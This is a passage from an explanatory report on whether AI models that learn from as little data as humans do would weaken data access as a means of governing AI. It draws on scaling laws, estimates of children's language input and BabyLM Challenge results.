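# Whether human-level sample efficiency would weaken data access as a means of governing AI

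## Background: data as an input to AI and as something that can be controlled

Sample efficiency, or data efficiency, is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are much less sample-efficient than people. A child learns to talk from thousands to hundreds of thousands of times less language than developers use to train a leading model. Because developers need so much data, outsiders who hold it have some control over AI development. Publishers can refuse to let developers use their text, and a laboratory can keep hazardous biological data off the internet. Many researchers are trying to reduce the amount of data that models need. If they succeeded, some of the controls that governments and rights holders now use might stop working, though others do not act on data.

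### Training a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers that start out random and are adjusted during training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model. At each position, the training program compares the prediction with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Researchers call the average prediction error the loss. Because the correct token is already in the text, nobody has to label the data, so developers can use much of the public web. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), reports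 that training sets now often reach trillions of tokens. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

A pretrained model can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant. Post-training then shapes its skills and behaviour through demonstrations, feedback and practice tasks. This stage can take very little data. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment, LIMA, in which 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of prompt and response were enough to make a pretrained model follow instructions well, which suggests that the model already had the knowledge and mainly learned a style of answering. Post-training now does more than teach style, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent gains to it and to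 extra computation at the time of use. Pretraining loss does not measure these gains. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model practises tasks and a reward signal strengthens whatever worked.

A model can also gain an ability without a new pretraining run. Through in-context learning, it can pick up a task from the prompt with no change to its parameters. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions highly capable models that researchers fine-tuned in this way on as few as 1,000 examples. Those examples depend on all the data the stronger model was trained on, so their small number is weak evidence of how much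 data the ability originally required. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, make both methods available to people who could never afford pretraining.

### Data, compute and algorithms

Writers on AI policy call data, compute and algorithms the "AI triad". Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text it comes to roughly 6ND, because each token costs about six operations per parameter. How the loss depends on N and D is an empirical matter. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to more than 400 trained models, which van Duijn and colleagues give as:

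L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. The second is the error added by having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the error added by training on a finite amount of text. For Hoffmann's own model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the second term is 0.08 and the third is 0.16, so limited text added about twice as much error as limited parameters. Both terms shrink slowly as models and datasets grow. Ten times as many tokens would cut the third term only by about half.

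Better algorithms change the constants in the scaling law, so a better architecture or training method gives a lower loss for the same model size N and amount of data D. Developers differ greatly in how efficiently they use compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that models at the 90th percentile turn compute into benchmark performance 41 times more efficiently than models at the 10th percentile.

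All three inputs have grown fast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence runs to December 2025, estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about 5 times a year and the size of datasets 2.5 times, while algorithmic efficiency improves 2 to 6 times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives higher but broadly consistent estimates for algorithms. The algorithmic figure measures savings in compute rather than data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a reduction in the training compute needed for the same capability, and includes better data among its causes. A developer who filters web text more carefully can therefore make software progress while collecting more text than before.

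### Sample efficiency and compute efficiency

Compute efficiency, meaning how little training compute a developer needs for a given level of performance, can fall as sample efficiency rises. Kaplan and others found in 2020 that larger models reach a given loss from fewer tokens. However, each token takes more compute because it passes through more parameters. By Hoffmann's formula, a model with twice Chinchilla's parameters would match its loss on about 30 per cent fewer tokens but use about 40 per cent more compute.

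Developers can also use more compute to learn more from the same data. They can train for many epochs (full passes over the training data) or build an ensemble by training several models separately and combining their predictions. When training repeats data, the D in the formula counts every token that passes through the model, including repeats, but a developer only has to find, buy or scrape the distinct text. Questions about data access therefore concern the amount of distinct text.

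Models that read raw bytes instead of tokens are another example. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) reports the conventional wisdom that byte-level models are more data-efficient and token-based models more compute-efficient. In the paper's own longer training runs, however, byte-level models no longer consistently outperformed token-based models when the data was matched. A method's advantage in sample efficiency at one scale may therefore not hold at another. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey of how developers adapt models to act as agents, holds that efficiency comparisons are meaningful only when researchers report data and compute together.

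A developer may also use more data than it needs. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter, although about 20 per parameter makes the best use of training compute. Developers train small models on this much data because small models are cheaper to run. Part of the gap between the amounts of data that models and people learn from is therefore a commercial choice by companies that had plenty of text.

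### Three meanings of "human-level"

Human-level sample efficiency means reaching a competence from no more data than a person needs. The phrase is empty until someone names the competence.

One possible standard for human-level sample efficiency is the language ability of a five-year-old, who can understand and produce ordinary sentences. Researchers already compete on something close to this standard in the BabyLM Challenge, which limits training text to between 10 million and 100 million tokens. A much harder standard is the general competence of an educated adult, reached from what a person hears, reads and sees over a few decades. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records scores above 90 per cent for leading models on undergraduate-level examinations, but developers had trained such models on trillions of tokens, so high scores don't show that a model meets this standard.

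The last measure of human sample efficiency is how quickly an adult learns a new skill. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) note in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* that people can learn an unfamiliar written character from a single example. This count leaves out the other characters the adult has seen over a lifetime, so a fair comparison would also leave out the model's pretraining data.

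A system could meet any one of these yardsticks and fail the others. A model that learned to write faultless simple sentences from 50 million tokens would know nothing of contract law and might need thousands of examples to learn a card game. A model that had read 15 trillion tokens might learn an obscure file format from one page in its prompt, matching an adult's speed at a new skill, but it would miss the other two yardsticks by an enormous factor. A system that learned from a library as efficiently as a student does might still need ten thousand worked cases to pick up a laboratory technique.

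The difference matters for policy because these comparisons involve different kinds of data. The child's language and the adult's general competence relate to the bulk text used in pretraining, a stage that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as particularly sensitive to policies on access to data and compute. Speed at learning a new skill relates to small, specialised datasets, and most dangerous datasets are of this kind.

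### What makes an input governable

Governments can try to steer AI through any of its inputs, but some are easier to control than others. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue for governing AI through compute because it matters a great deal to what a model can do and because an authority can control it in practice. They judge how controllable an input is by four criteria: whether an authority can detect it, count it and withhold it from particular users (excludability), and whether only a few suppliers make it.

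Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four criteria, and data low on detection and concentration of supply and medium on the other two. A cluster for training leading models holds tens of thousands of chips and draws up to dozens of megawatts, which is hard to hide, whereas a training set the size of Chinchilla's takes up about six terabytes and fits on one large hard disk. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two people cannot use the same computing power at once. Data stays private only until its owner publishes it, after which anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and removing the original does not remove the copies. Chips have a measurable speed and memory. Tokens are easy to count too, but *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that two datasets with equal token counts can differ widely in diversity, redundancy and quality. One company, TSMC, makes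 the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only one other company, ASML, produces, while text comes from everyone who writes.

Those ratings describe data in general, but an unpublished collection held in one laboratory has a single supplier, and its owner can withhold it. On those two criteria, it resembles chips more than it resembles data on the web.

*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) argues for putting data at the centre. It objects to rules based on FLOP or parameter counts, comparing them to judging an engine by its size without asking what fuel goes into it. It argues that the largest models are not necessarily the most dangerous, and that a focus on data would be more durable, partly because existing laws on sensitive data could then apply. This conflicts less than it seems to with the case against relying on data, because the case for data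 mainly concerns what the risk depends on, while the case against mainly concerns what an authority can control. Data may well be a very important input that is also hard to control.

Existing and proposed controls on AI act on different inputs. A data licence is permission from a rights holder to use data. A developer licence is permission from a state to train or release a model. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. A US executive order of October 2023 set one at 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Export controls limit who can buy chips.

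### The access effect and the performance effect

Tucker and colleagues offer a simple way to think about what a gain in data efficiency does. Let f(d) be the performance a developer gets from an amount of data d. They assume that more data always helps and that beyond some point each addition helps less. In the version most useful here, a gain in efficiency multiplies the effective amount of data by a constant:

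f_new(d) = f(a·d), with a greater than 1

This has two effects. The access effect is that more actors can reach a given level of performance, because it now takes less data. The performance effect is that an actor gets more performance from the data it already has. The paper bases its predictions about competition and misuse on these two effects.

Hoffmann's formula can serve as f, with lower loss meaning better performance. For a model with 70 billion parameters and a = 10, a developer with 1.4 trillion tokens reaches a loss of 1.94 before the gain in sample efficiency, and one with 140 billion tokens reaches 2.08. After the gain, the smaller developer reaches 1.94 with a tenth of the text previously needed, which is the access effect. The larger developer improves to 1.86, which is the performance effect. The gap between them shrinks by almost half, but the larger developer still has the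 lower loss.

In this model, multiplying sample efficiency by a factor a has two opposing effects on the marginal value of data. Each new item counts a times over, which is why Tucker and colleagues write that the gain raises data's marginal value. But the developer is also further along the curve, where returns are lower. With Hoffmann's exponent the second effect is stronger, so at a = 10 an additional token reduces the loss by only about half as much as it did before. A rights holder selling text to a developer would want to know which effect is stronger for that text.

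The model leaves out the cost of computation and assumes that *a* is the same for all data and all developers. Real methods may help with grammar but not virology, or may stay secret inside one company.

Reducing a model's data needs to a person's would require *a* to be at least in the thousands. If researchers achieved that, would control over data access still give states and rights holders any say in who builds capable AI, or would they have to rely on controls over chips and developers?

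## How much language children hear

Nobody has counted every word a child hears before starting school, so researchers record part of a childhood and estimate the rest. Their estimates differ by up to a factor of ten, depending on what they recorded, whose speech they counted and how they scaled it up. That uncertainty, though large for developmental psychology, is small compared with the gap between the number of words children hear and the number language models are trained on.

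### Recording, sampling and extrapolating

The best-known early figures came from home visits. *A Naturalistic Home Observational Approach to Preschoolers' Language, Cognition, and Behavior* reports that, for a study published in 1995, Betty Hart and Todd Risley sent trained researchers to 42 families once a month for 28 months. Each visit lasted an hour, so the researchers observed each child for 28 hours, less than 0.2 per cent of a child's waking time over four years. Parents may also change how much they talk when someone is watching.

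Many researchers now have the child wear a small recorder in a pocket all day. Software called LENA estimates how many words adults spoke within about ten feet of the child, as *How many words are Australian children hearing in the first year* explains. The count includes conversations between adults that the child overheard, and leaves out other children's speech. *Predicting developmental outcomes in middle childhood* reports a correlation of 0.79 between the software's counts and counts from human transcripts of 64 five-minute excerpts. That is good evidence that the software can tell talkative homes from quiet ones, but weaker evidence that its totals are accurate, because software that always counted 20 per cent too many words would correlate just as well.

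To find out who was speaking to whom, researchers have to listen to the recordings themselves, and they can only listen to samples. Bunce, Soderstrom and colleagues (2024), in *A cross-linguistic examination of young children's everyday language experiences*, picked clips at random, because the busiest parts of a day do not show what a child hears on average. Bergelson, Casillas and colleagues (2019), in *What Do North American Babies Hear?*, chose stretches in which the software had already detected adults talking. Their method allows comparisons between families but, they warn, it cannot show how much speech children hear over a day.

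Extrapolating to longer periods requires further assumptions, such as how many hours a day children are awake. Emmanuel Dupoux, in *Cognitive Science in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), converted several studies to a common scale by assuming that infants are awake for nine hours a day and that a word lasts 0.4 seconds. The Stanford psychologist Michael Frank, in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026), assumed 12 waking hours. His average rate of 1,537 words an hour then gives 561,000 words a month. The same rate over Dupoux's nine hours a day would give about 420,000.

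The First 1,000 Days project at Princeton came closest to recording everything. From 2022 to 2025, it ran cameras and microphones for 12 to 14 hours a day in the main rooms of 15 American homes. *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues, 2026) describes how software found the minutes that contained speech, worked out from the video which room the infant was in, and transcribed the sound from that room. This removes most of the extrapolation but introduces other errors. The recordings miss nights, outings and rooms without equipment. When the software reported that the infant was present, it was wrong about a quarter of the time. Its transcripts contained only 59 per cent of the words human annotators wrote down. Two annotators agreed with each other no better, probably because so much household speech is faint or only partly audible.

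### Totals by age five and age twenty

In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), Frank estimates that children receive between 100,000 and 1 million words of language input a month, which adds up to 6 million to 60 million words by age five. By age twenty, the lower bound is about 30 million words and the upper bound is about 200 million words of speech, though someone who reads two or three books a week for 10 to 15 years could reach 400 million. Frank calls the upper bound soft. The lower bound is also weakly supported, because he cites Bergelson and colleagues for it, and their samples could not measure raw rates.

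Other measurements nevertheless fall within almost the same range. LENA counts for 84 two-year-olds in *Growing Up in a Digital World* ranged from 4,228 to 34,418 adult words a day, or roughly 130,000 to 1.05 million a month. For *Mapping the Early Language Environment Using All-Day Recordings and Automated Analysis*, Gilkerson, Richards and colleagues (2017) collected 3,213 twelve-hour recordings of children between 2 and 48 months old. From their data, *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) derives 2 million to 7 million words a year, including overheard speech. At 7 million words a year, a child would need about 14 years to hear 100 million words, the most the BabyLM Challenge allows. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) estimates that children hear 10 million to 35 million words by age five based on Gilkerson's data, and 15 million to 55 million based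 on Hart and Risley's.

The First 1,000 Days recordings provide a more direct check. In *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) analysed eight of the infants and obtained 1,900 to 6,600 hours of speech for each, containing 6 million to 27 million words. Over the median recording period of 960 days, that is roughly 190,000 to 850,000 words a month. At that rate, a child would hear 11 million to 51 million words by age five. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, because the children also heard speech outside the home. These results show that Frank's range is realistic for ordinary American homes, though eight volunteer families in one country can't establish the limits for children in general.

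Researchers disagree more about how much the amount varies with social class. *How much should you talk to your toddler?* summarises Hart and Risley's "word gap" claim that children in higher-status homes heard up to 30 million more words over four years than children in lower-status ones. Gilkerson and colleagues also found that children in lower-status homes heard fewer adult words, but they put the difference at only about 4 million by age four, and families within each group varied widely. In a 2018 study, Douglas Sperry and colleagues found no clear pattern by class. When they counted speech from everyone around the child, some poor households had the most talk of all, so part of the dispute is about whose words to count. Frank's hourly average draws on transcripts from both Hart and Risley's study and Sperry's, so it does not depend on either side being right. Even a gap of 30 million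 words would change the comparison with a language model by only a small factor.

Counting overheard speech makes a bigger difference to the total. Bunce and colleagues studied 69 children in five language groups and found that children heard more speech between adults than speech addressed to them in every group. They also cite studies of the Tsimane' of Bolivia in which people spoke directly to young children for as little as half a minute an hour. At Dupoux's 0.4 seconds a word and 12 waking hours a day, this would be only about 1.6 million words by age five. In two other rural societies, in Mexico and Papua New Guinea, adults seldom address children, but the children still reach the main language milestones at about the usual ages, although their vocabulary may depend more on how much people speak to them directly. Either these children learn a great deal from conversations around them,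 or they need even less language than the usual totals suggest.

Children also learn words more efficiently as they get older. Frank fitted a statistical model to parents' reports on 1,841 children who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In this model, the odds that a child says a particular word grow in proportion to t^κ, where t is the child's age. Age can stand in for the amount of speech heard, because the hourly rate stays about the same between 8 and 36 months. If each word heard counted equally, κ would be 1, and 10 per cent more experience would raise the odds by 10 per cent. Frank's estimates of κ run from 10.6 to 13.3, so 10 per cent more experience roughly triples the odds. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" after hearing it a few times at the zoo. Language models that Frank trained on child-directed speech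 showed no such acceleration. Its cause in children is uncertain, because their memory and processing speed mature while the words they already know help them to work out new ones. Whatever the cause, a single ratio for the whole of childhood averages over years in which the child's efficiency is rising.

### The gap in numbers

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, made a widely accessible version of the comparison in a June 2026 essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, which gives roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. He puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. For a model that reads 30 trillion, the ratio is

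30,000,000,000,000 / 200,000,000 = 150,000.

The table shows how this ratio varies by person and model, with Frank's word counts converted into tokens at three quarters of a word per token.

| Person | Tokens heard or read | Chinchilla (1.4 trillion tokens) | Llama 3 (15 trillion) | A model with 30 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old, low estimate | 8 million | 175,000 | 1.9 million | 3.8 million |
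| Five-year-old, high estimate | 80 million | 17,500 | 190,000 | 375,000 |
| Twenty-year-old, low estimate | 40 million | 35,000 | 375,000 | 750,000 |
| Adult, 200 million tokens | 200 million | 7,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| Twenty-year-old, high estimate with reading | 530 million | 2,600 | 28,000 | 56,000 |

The ratio falls about five- to sevenfold between ages five and twenty. Heavy reading halves it for someone who already hears a great deal of speech. The choice of model matters more: replacing Chinchilla with a model trained on 30 trillion tokens multiplies every ratio by 21. Part of that increase arises because companies train small models on extra text for commercial reasons. The ratios for five-year-olds are the least meaningful, because a five-year-old can't do most of what a leading model can.

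Two hundred million tokens, the human figure in this comparison, is about 150 million words, or 1,500 books of 100,000 words each, and takes up less than a gigabyte. Out-of-copyright books alone contain far more. If developers could train a generally competent model on that much ordinary text, publishers could not stop them by withholding their archives, though a publisher might still own the only good source on a specialised subject.

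Patel argues that the gap extends beyond language. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand times more data for their self-driving systems, even if the teenager's previous 16 years of physical experience count as training data. He gives no source for this figure. The companies also want their cars to drive much more safely than a teenager.

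### Whether the comparison is fair

Evolution can't have given newborns anything like a finished set of parameters, because the human genome is too small to hold one. A common objection is that evolution has already done the equivalent of pretraining, so that a newborn starts far ahead of a model with random parameters. Patel answers by comparing the genome, which he puts at 3 gigabytes, with the terabytes of parameters in a leading model. The genome is actually about 0.75 gigabytes, since it has about 3 billion base pairs and each is one of four letters, which takes two bits. The brain has something like 100 trillion synapses, so the genome has about one bit for every 17,000 of them.

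Evolution could still have passed on something very useful. Patel accepts that it may have found good hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, and good loss functions, which define the errors that learning reduces. Frank discusses the possibility that infants begin with some "core knowledge" of objects, agents and events, or with brain structures that let them acquire it quickly. A small inheritance of this kind might greatly reduce how much experience a child needs, so evolution may well explain much of the gap. The gap would still be relevant to governance, because whatever evolution found fits into less than a gigabyte, which suggests that a training method with the same effect could be compact enough to copy easily.

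Patel also argues that evolution can't explain why models need so much data after pretraining. An educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language, but developers pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for each skill. This argument is persuasive for many professional skills, but less so for tasks that a pretrained model can learn from its prompt.

The objection that word counts leave out the senses changes the arithmetic more. Children also see, touch and hear the things that people talk about. Patel estimates that sensory experience would bring a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. A training set of 30 trillion tokens is 3,000 times larger than a total of 10 billion, but only 100 times larger than a total of 300 billion. These figures depend on an arbitrary choice of how finely to divide up experience. A total of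 100 billion is about 260 tokens per waking second, and a different way of encoding vision could easily give ten times more or less. A fair count would also have to include the images, audio and video that developers now use to train many models.

Patel replies that blind and deaf people lack a large part of this input and are as intelligent as anyone else. He adds that deaf people who communicate through signing and reading take in far less than 200 million tokens of language. He cites no studies for either claim, and the second is doubtful for children who grow up among fluent signers, because signing is language too. Blindness and deafness do show that general intelligence doesn't depend on hearing or on the huge quantity of data that comes through the eyes, but they don't show that people could do without sensory experience altogether. Blind people can still connect words with things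 through hearing and touch, and deaf people can do so through sight and touch. A modest amount of such experience may matter far more than its quantity suggests.

Frank's other explanation for the gap is social. Much of what a child hears comes from people responding to that child, often in simpler sentences, about things both can see. A child can ask a question or point at something and get an answer that clears up a particular confusion. In pretraining, a model predicts text written for someone else. In *How strong is the relationship between caregiver speech and language development?*, a meta-analysis of 71 studies, Coffey and Snedeker note that talking to young children tends to go with better language outcomes, although the studies differ greatly in design. The children in Mexico and Papua New Guinea learn to talk on schedule with little speech addressed to them, which counts against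 the strongest version of this explanation. But they also watch and take part in family life, and other children talk to them, so the speech they hear comes with a social and physical setting that a model's text lacks.

Interaction alone does not make current models sample-efficient either. Reinforcement learning is interactive, but Patel notes that a common method has the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

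The comparison is also difficult because, as Frank points out, researchers usually give children simple tasks with plenty of help and give models complex reasoning problems in text. Models also use some of their extra data to learn far more facts than any person knows, across many languages and professions. The ratio of 150,000 therefore probably overstates how much less efficiently a model learns any one thing. Frank expects a gap to remain under fairer tests, because adults can pass most of the tests given to models after hearing and reading a tiny fraction as much language. Researchers can measure the difference more directly by training a model on no more language than a child hears and giving both the same test.

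## What models learn from a child's amount of language

The BabyLM Challenge is an annual competition, first held in 2023, in which researchers train the best language model they can on roughly as many words as a person hears while growing up. The organisers want to understand how children acquire language and to find training methods that need less text. Other groups have since trained models on recordings from individual homes. Models trained on so little language learn a good deal of grammar but very little about the world.

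### Rules and tests

The competition's Strict track allows 100 million words of training text, and its Strict-Small track allows 10 million. Frank estimates that a five-year-old has heard 6 million to 60 million words, so the smaller limit is near the bottom of that range and the larger is well above the top. The organisers provide a collection of text, any of which teams may replace with their own. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) lists the collection's largest parts as 29 million words of conversation with children, 26 million of children's stories, 20 million of film subtitles and 15 million of simplified Wikipedia articles. Most of the rest is adult conversation.

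Most of the tests give a model two sentences and check whether it assigns the better one a higher probability. BLiMP tests grammar with pairs such as "the keys are lost" and "the keys is lost". EWoK tests everyday knowledge by pairing a plausible statement about a situation with an implausible one. Guessing would score 50 per cent on either test. GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE consist of reading tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The model first trains on labelled examples of each of these tasks, up to 10,000 under the 2025 rules. Later rounds added tests, including one on which box each object is in after a series of moves and one on the past tense of invented verbs.

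### Scores since 2023

Researchers at the University of Oslo won the first two rounds. Their 2023 entry, ELC-BERT, was a variant of LTG-BERT, an earlier Oslo model designed for small datasets. The organisers reported that ELC-BERT narrowly beat Llama 2 on BLiMP, although Meta had trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, about 15,000 times as many as the Strict track allows. ELC-BERT also beat Llama 2 on MSGS, which tests whether a model generalises from grammatical structure or from superficial cues, but did worse on GLUE.

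The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, combines GPT-style training, in which a model predicts each token from the tokens before it, with BERT-style training, in which a model predicts hidden tokens from the words on both sides. GPT-BERT predicts a hidden token one position earlier than a BERT-style model normally would, at the position where a GPT-style model would predict it, so a single network can train on both tasks with the same text. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that GPT-BERT beat the LTG-BERT baseline. In the same round, a model trained on 10 million words scored higher on BLiMP than the Llama model that the organisers used for reference. Scores for world knowledge stayed close to chance.

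In 2024, teams could train on the same text as many times as they liked, and models trained with more passes did better. In 2025, Charpentier and colleagues capped training at 1 billion words in the Strict track and 100 million in Strict-Small, counting repeats. This allows ten passes over a full-sized collection. They argued that children do not hear the same input dozens or hundreds of times, and that unlimited repetition favours teams with more computing power.

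Progress in 2025 was modest. The organisers entered GPT-BERT as a baseline, and no team in the Strict track beat it. Its best version averaged 63.0 on the language tasks, against 58.4 for the track's winning entry and 55.4 for plain GPT-2, a design from 2019. The Strict-Small winner, which hid difficult words more often than easy ones during training, scored 58.3, one point above the best GPT-BERT baseline. Some Strict models roughly matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP, but all scored below both that model and people on GLUE.

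These scores show roughly how far better methods have reduced the need for text. With 10 million words, GPT-BERT averaged 57.3, more than GPT-2 achieved with 100 million, so on this average the gain in sample efficiency over GPT-2, the factor *a*, is more than ten. The gain in grammar is smaller. On the 2026 leaderboard, *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) gives BLiMP scores of 71.7 for GPT-BERT and 65.2 for GPT-2 from 10 million words, while *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) gives 74.7 for GPT-2 from 100 million. If GPT-2's score rises by the same amount each time its text doubles, it would need about five times as much text to match GPT-BERT. Matching a person's general competence would require a gain in the thousands.

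The 2026 scores show no sudden advance. GPT-BERT remains a strong baseline in the Strict track, where its versions score between 74.6 and 79.3 on BLiMP. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026) changed the network so that it handles relations between words separately from the words themselves. With 10 million words of training text, this improved grammar most on problems such as subject-verb agreement. The paper's best model ranked sixth of 55 in the Strict track at the time of writing, and one of its models had the track's highest EWoK score. In Strict-Small, the official GPT-2 and GPT-BERT baselines scored 50.6 and 49.5 on EWoK, no better than guessing.

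### What the scores leave out

None of the 2024 tests required a model to write anything. The test about objects in boxes originally required a written answer, but the organisers changed it to a choice among five when they adopted it in 2025. The challenge has also never tested whether a model can write a program, solve a mathematical problem or recall specialised facts. When a small model beats Llama on BLiMP, this shows only that it is better at telling certain grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

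Even as a test of grammar, BLiMP is easier than what people do. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) point out that a person can judge a sentence without seeing a near-identical alternative. They also cite an argument that the probability a model gives a sentence depends mainly on the sentence's meaning, which would make probability a poor measure of grammar. They conclude that models trained on realistic amounts and kinds of text generally score below humans on tests of syntax.

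The training text often differs greatly from what children hear. GPT-BERT's winning entry in 2024 used equal parts of the official collection, educational web pages and Cosmopedia, a set of machine-written texts. Bazin and colleagues calculate that only about 10 per cent of this mixture was speech to children, and that the 2025 winner in Strict-Small used no such speech. This makes the models worse evidence about children, but for AI governance, the small amount of text a developer needs matters more than its resemblance to speech to children. Using text closer to what children hear hasn't consistently improved scores, and neither has putting simple sentences before difficult ones.

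Machine-written text raises a bigger problem, because the word limits don't count all the data used to produce it. The 2026 rules, set out in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), let a team use a larger model to write training text or comment on the small model's answers. The words the larger model supplies count towards the limit, but the text its developer trained it on does not, unless the small model also learns from the larger model's probabilities. In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026) used a language model to summarise the official English text and translate it into Dutch and Chinese. Together with two other changes, this raised their score in the new multilingual track by 11 points and put them in first place when they submitted. Some of that gain came indirectly from the far larger body of text used to train the model that wrote the summaries,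 and a team without access to such a model could not have obtained that part of the gain from the same number of words.

### Training on what one family says

In *Baby Scale*, Stanford researchers Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) tested what a model can learn from the talk in children's homes. They used transcripts of recordings from head-mounted cameras worn by children aged 6 to 36 months in 20 English-speaking families. They trained one model on each family's transcripts and another on all the transcripts together, and repeated every experiment five times from different random starting points. The tests used only words that appear somewhere in the transcripts, so a model could not fail an item merely because no family had used the word.

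The table gives results for their larger GPT-2 and GPT-BERT models. Zorro tests grammar with simple vocabulary, and COMPS tests whether a model assigns the right properties to things and extends them to new examples of a category. Guessing would score 50 on these two tests and on EWoK. Word similarity is the correlation between the model's ratings of how similar words are and people's ratings, and guessing would score about zero.

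| Model and training text | Tokens | Grammar (Zorro) | Word similarity | Properties (COMPS) | World knowledge (EWoK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, average of single families | 142,094 | 55.2 | 0.05 | 50.1 | 50.2 |
| GPT-2, largest single family | 725,600 | 58.1 | 0.04 | 50.2 | 50.1 |
| GPT-2, all 20 families | 2,841,873 | 67.1 | 0.15 | 50.5 | 50.1 |
| GPT-BERT, average of single families | 142,094 | 57.8 | 0.04 | 50.0 | 50.1 |
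| GPT-BERT, largest single family | 725,600 | 59.1 | 0.07 | 50.2 | 50.3 |
| GPT-BERT, all 20 families | 2,841,873 | 67.0 | 0.17 | 50.9 | 50.0 |

Twenty times as much text raised the grammar score by 9 to 12 points and left world knowledge unchanged. The difference between the average family and the largest one is less certain, because GPT-2's grammar score for the largest family varied by more than three points between training runs.

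The experiment is a severe test of the models because all 20 families together supply only about 2.1 million words, which by Frank's estimates a child hears in between two months and two years. Nobody expects a child to know much about the world from that many words alone, so Feng and colleagues also trained models on up to 200 million words of simple dialogue written by GPT-4. On the tests of meaning and world knowledge, these models improved faster with more text than models trained on the family transcripts. One likely reason is that GPT-4 described many things that a parent and child can see. The dialogues also depend on GPT-4's own training data, so the results don't show that 200 million words of ordinary conversation would work equally well.

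The amount of text did not fully explain which families' transcripts produced better models. The variety of the language and features of the conversation, such as how speakers take turns, also helped predict the models' scores. Developmental psychologists have found similar features in the speech that helps children most. If the same is true at larger scales, a developer could use less text by choosing it more carefully, and the owners of especially useful text would have more bargaining power than its length alone would give them.

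### Learning from speech one day at a time

Every model described so far starts from written words, whereas an infant has to find the words in a stream of sound. In *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv and colleagues built a system from the First 1,000 Days recordings of eight children. It starts with speech, random parameters and no list of sounds or words. Its first part sorts the sound into units 20 milliseconds long. Once these units are stable, a second part learns to predict the next unit from the ones before it. If the system can reliably predict a whole sequence of units, it adds the sequence to a dictionary as a learned word or phrase.

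The system trains on speech from each child's family in the order it was spoken. At the end of each day of training, it also reviews a limited amount of speech from earlier days, drawing more often on recent days. The researchers modelled this on the replay of memories during sleep. Ordinary training, unlike a child's experience, shuffles the whole collection and goes through it several times.

Over the equivalent of about a year, the system learned thousands of words and units that correspond to the sounds of English. Its vocabulary grew about as fast as that of the child whose speech it had heard, as long as it replayed earlier speech. This is strong evidence that a machine with no built-in knowledge of language can discover words from the amount of speech a child hears.

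However, the system had an easier task than an infant. The home recordings were full of echoes and background noise, so the researchers transcribed them automatically and used a speech synthesiser to turn the transcripts back into clean speech. Both programs had been trained on other people's speech, and they separated the words from the noise before the system received any input. The close match with individual children is also less impressive than it seems, because differences between children in the model depend partly on three settings, including how much it replays. Finally, a word in the system's dictionary is only a predictable sequence of sounds, whereas a child usually has some idea of what a cup is when a parent reports that the child knows "cup".

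### Why children need fewer examples as they grow

The First 1,000 Days system matches the pace of early word learning, but conventional language models do not speed up as children do. Frank's model of vocabulary growth is a way to measure the difference. Earlier accounts compare each word to a bucket that fills with a drop every time the child hears the word. In Frank's version, the drops get bigger as the child gets older. The probability P that a child says a particular word depends on the child's ability θ and the word's difficulty δ:

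P = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)), where θ = ξ + κ log(t / a₀) + log H

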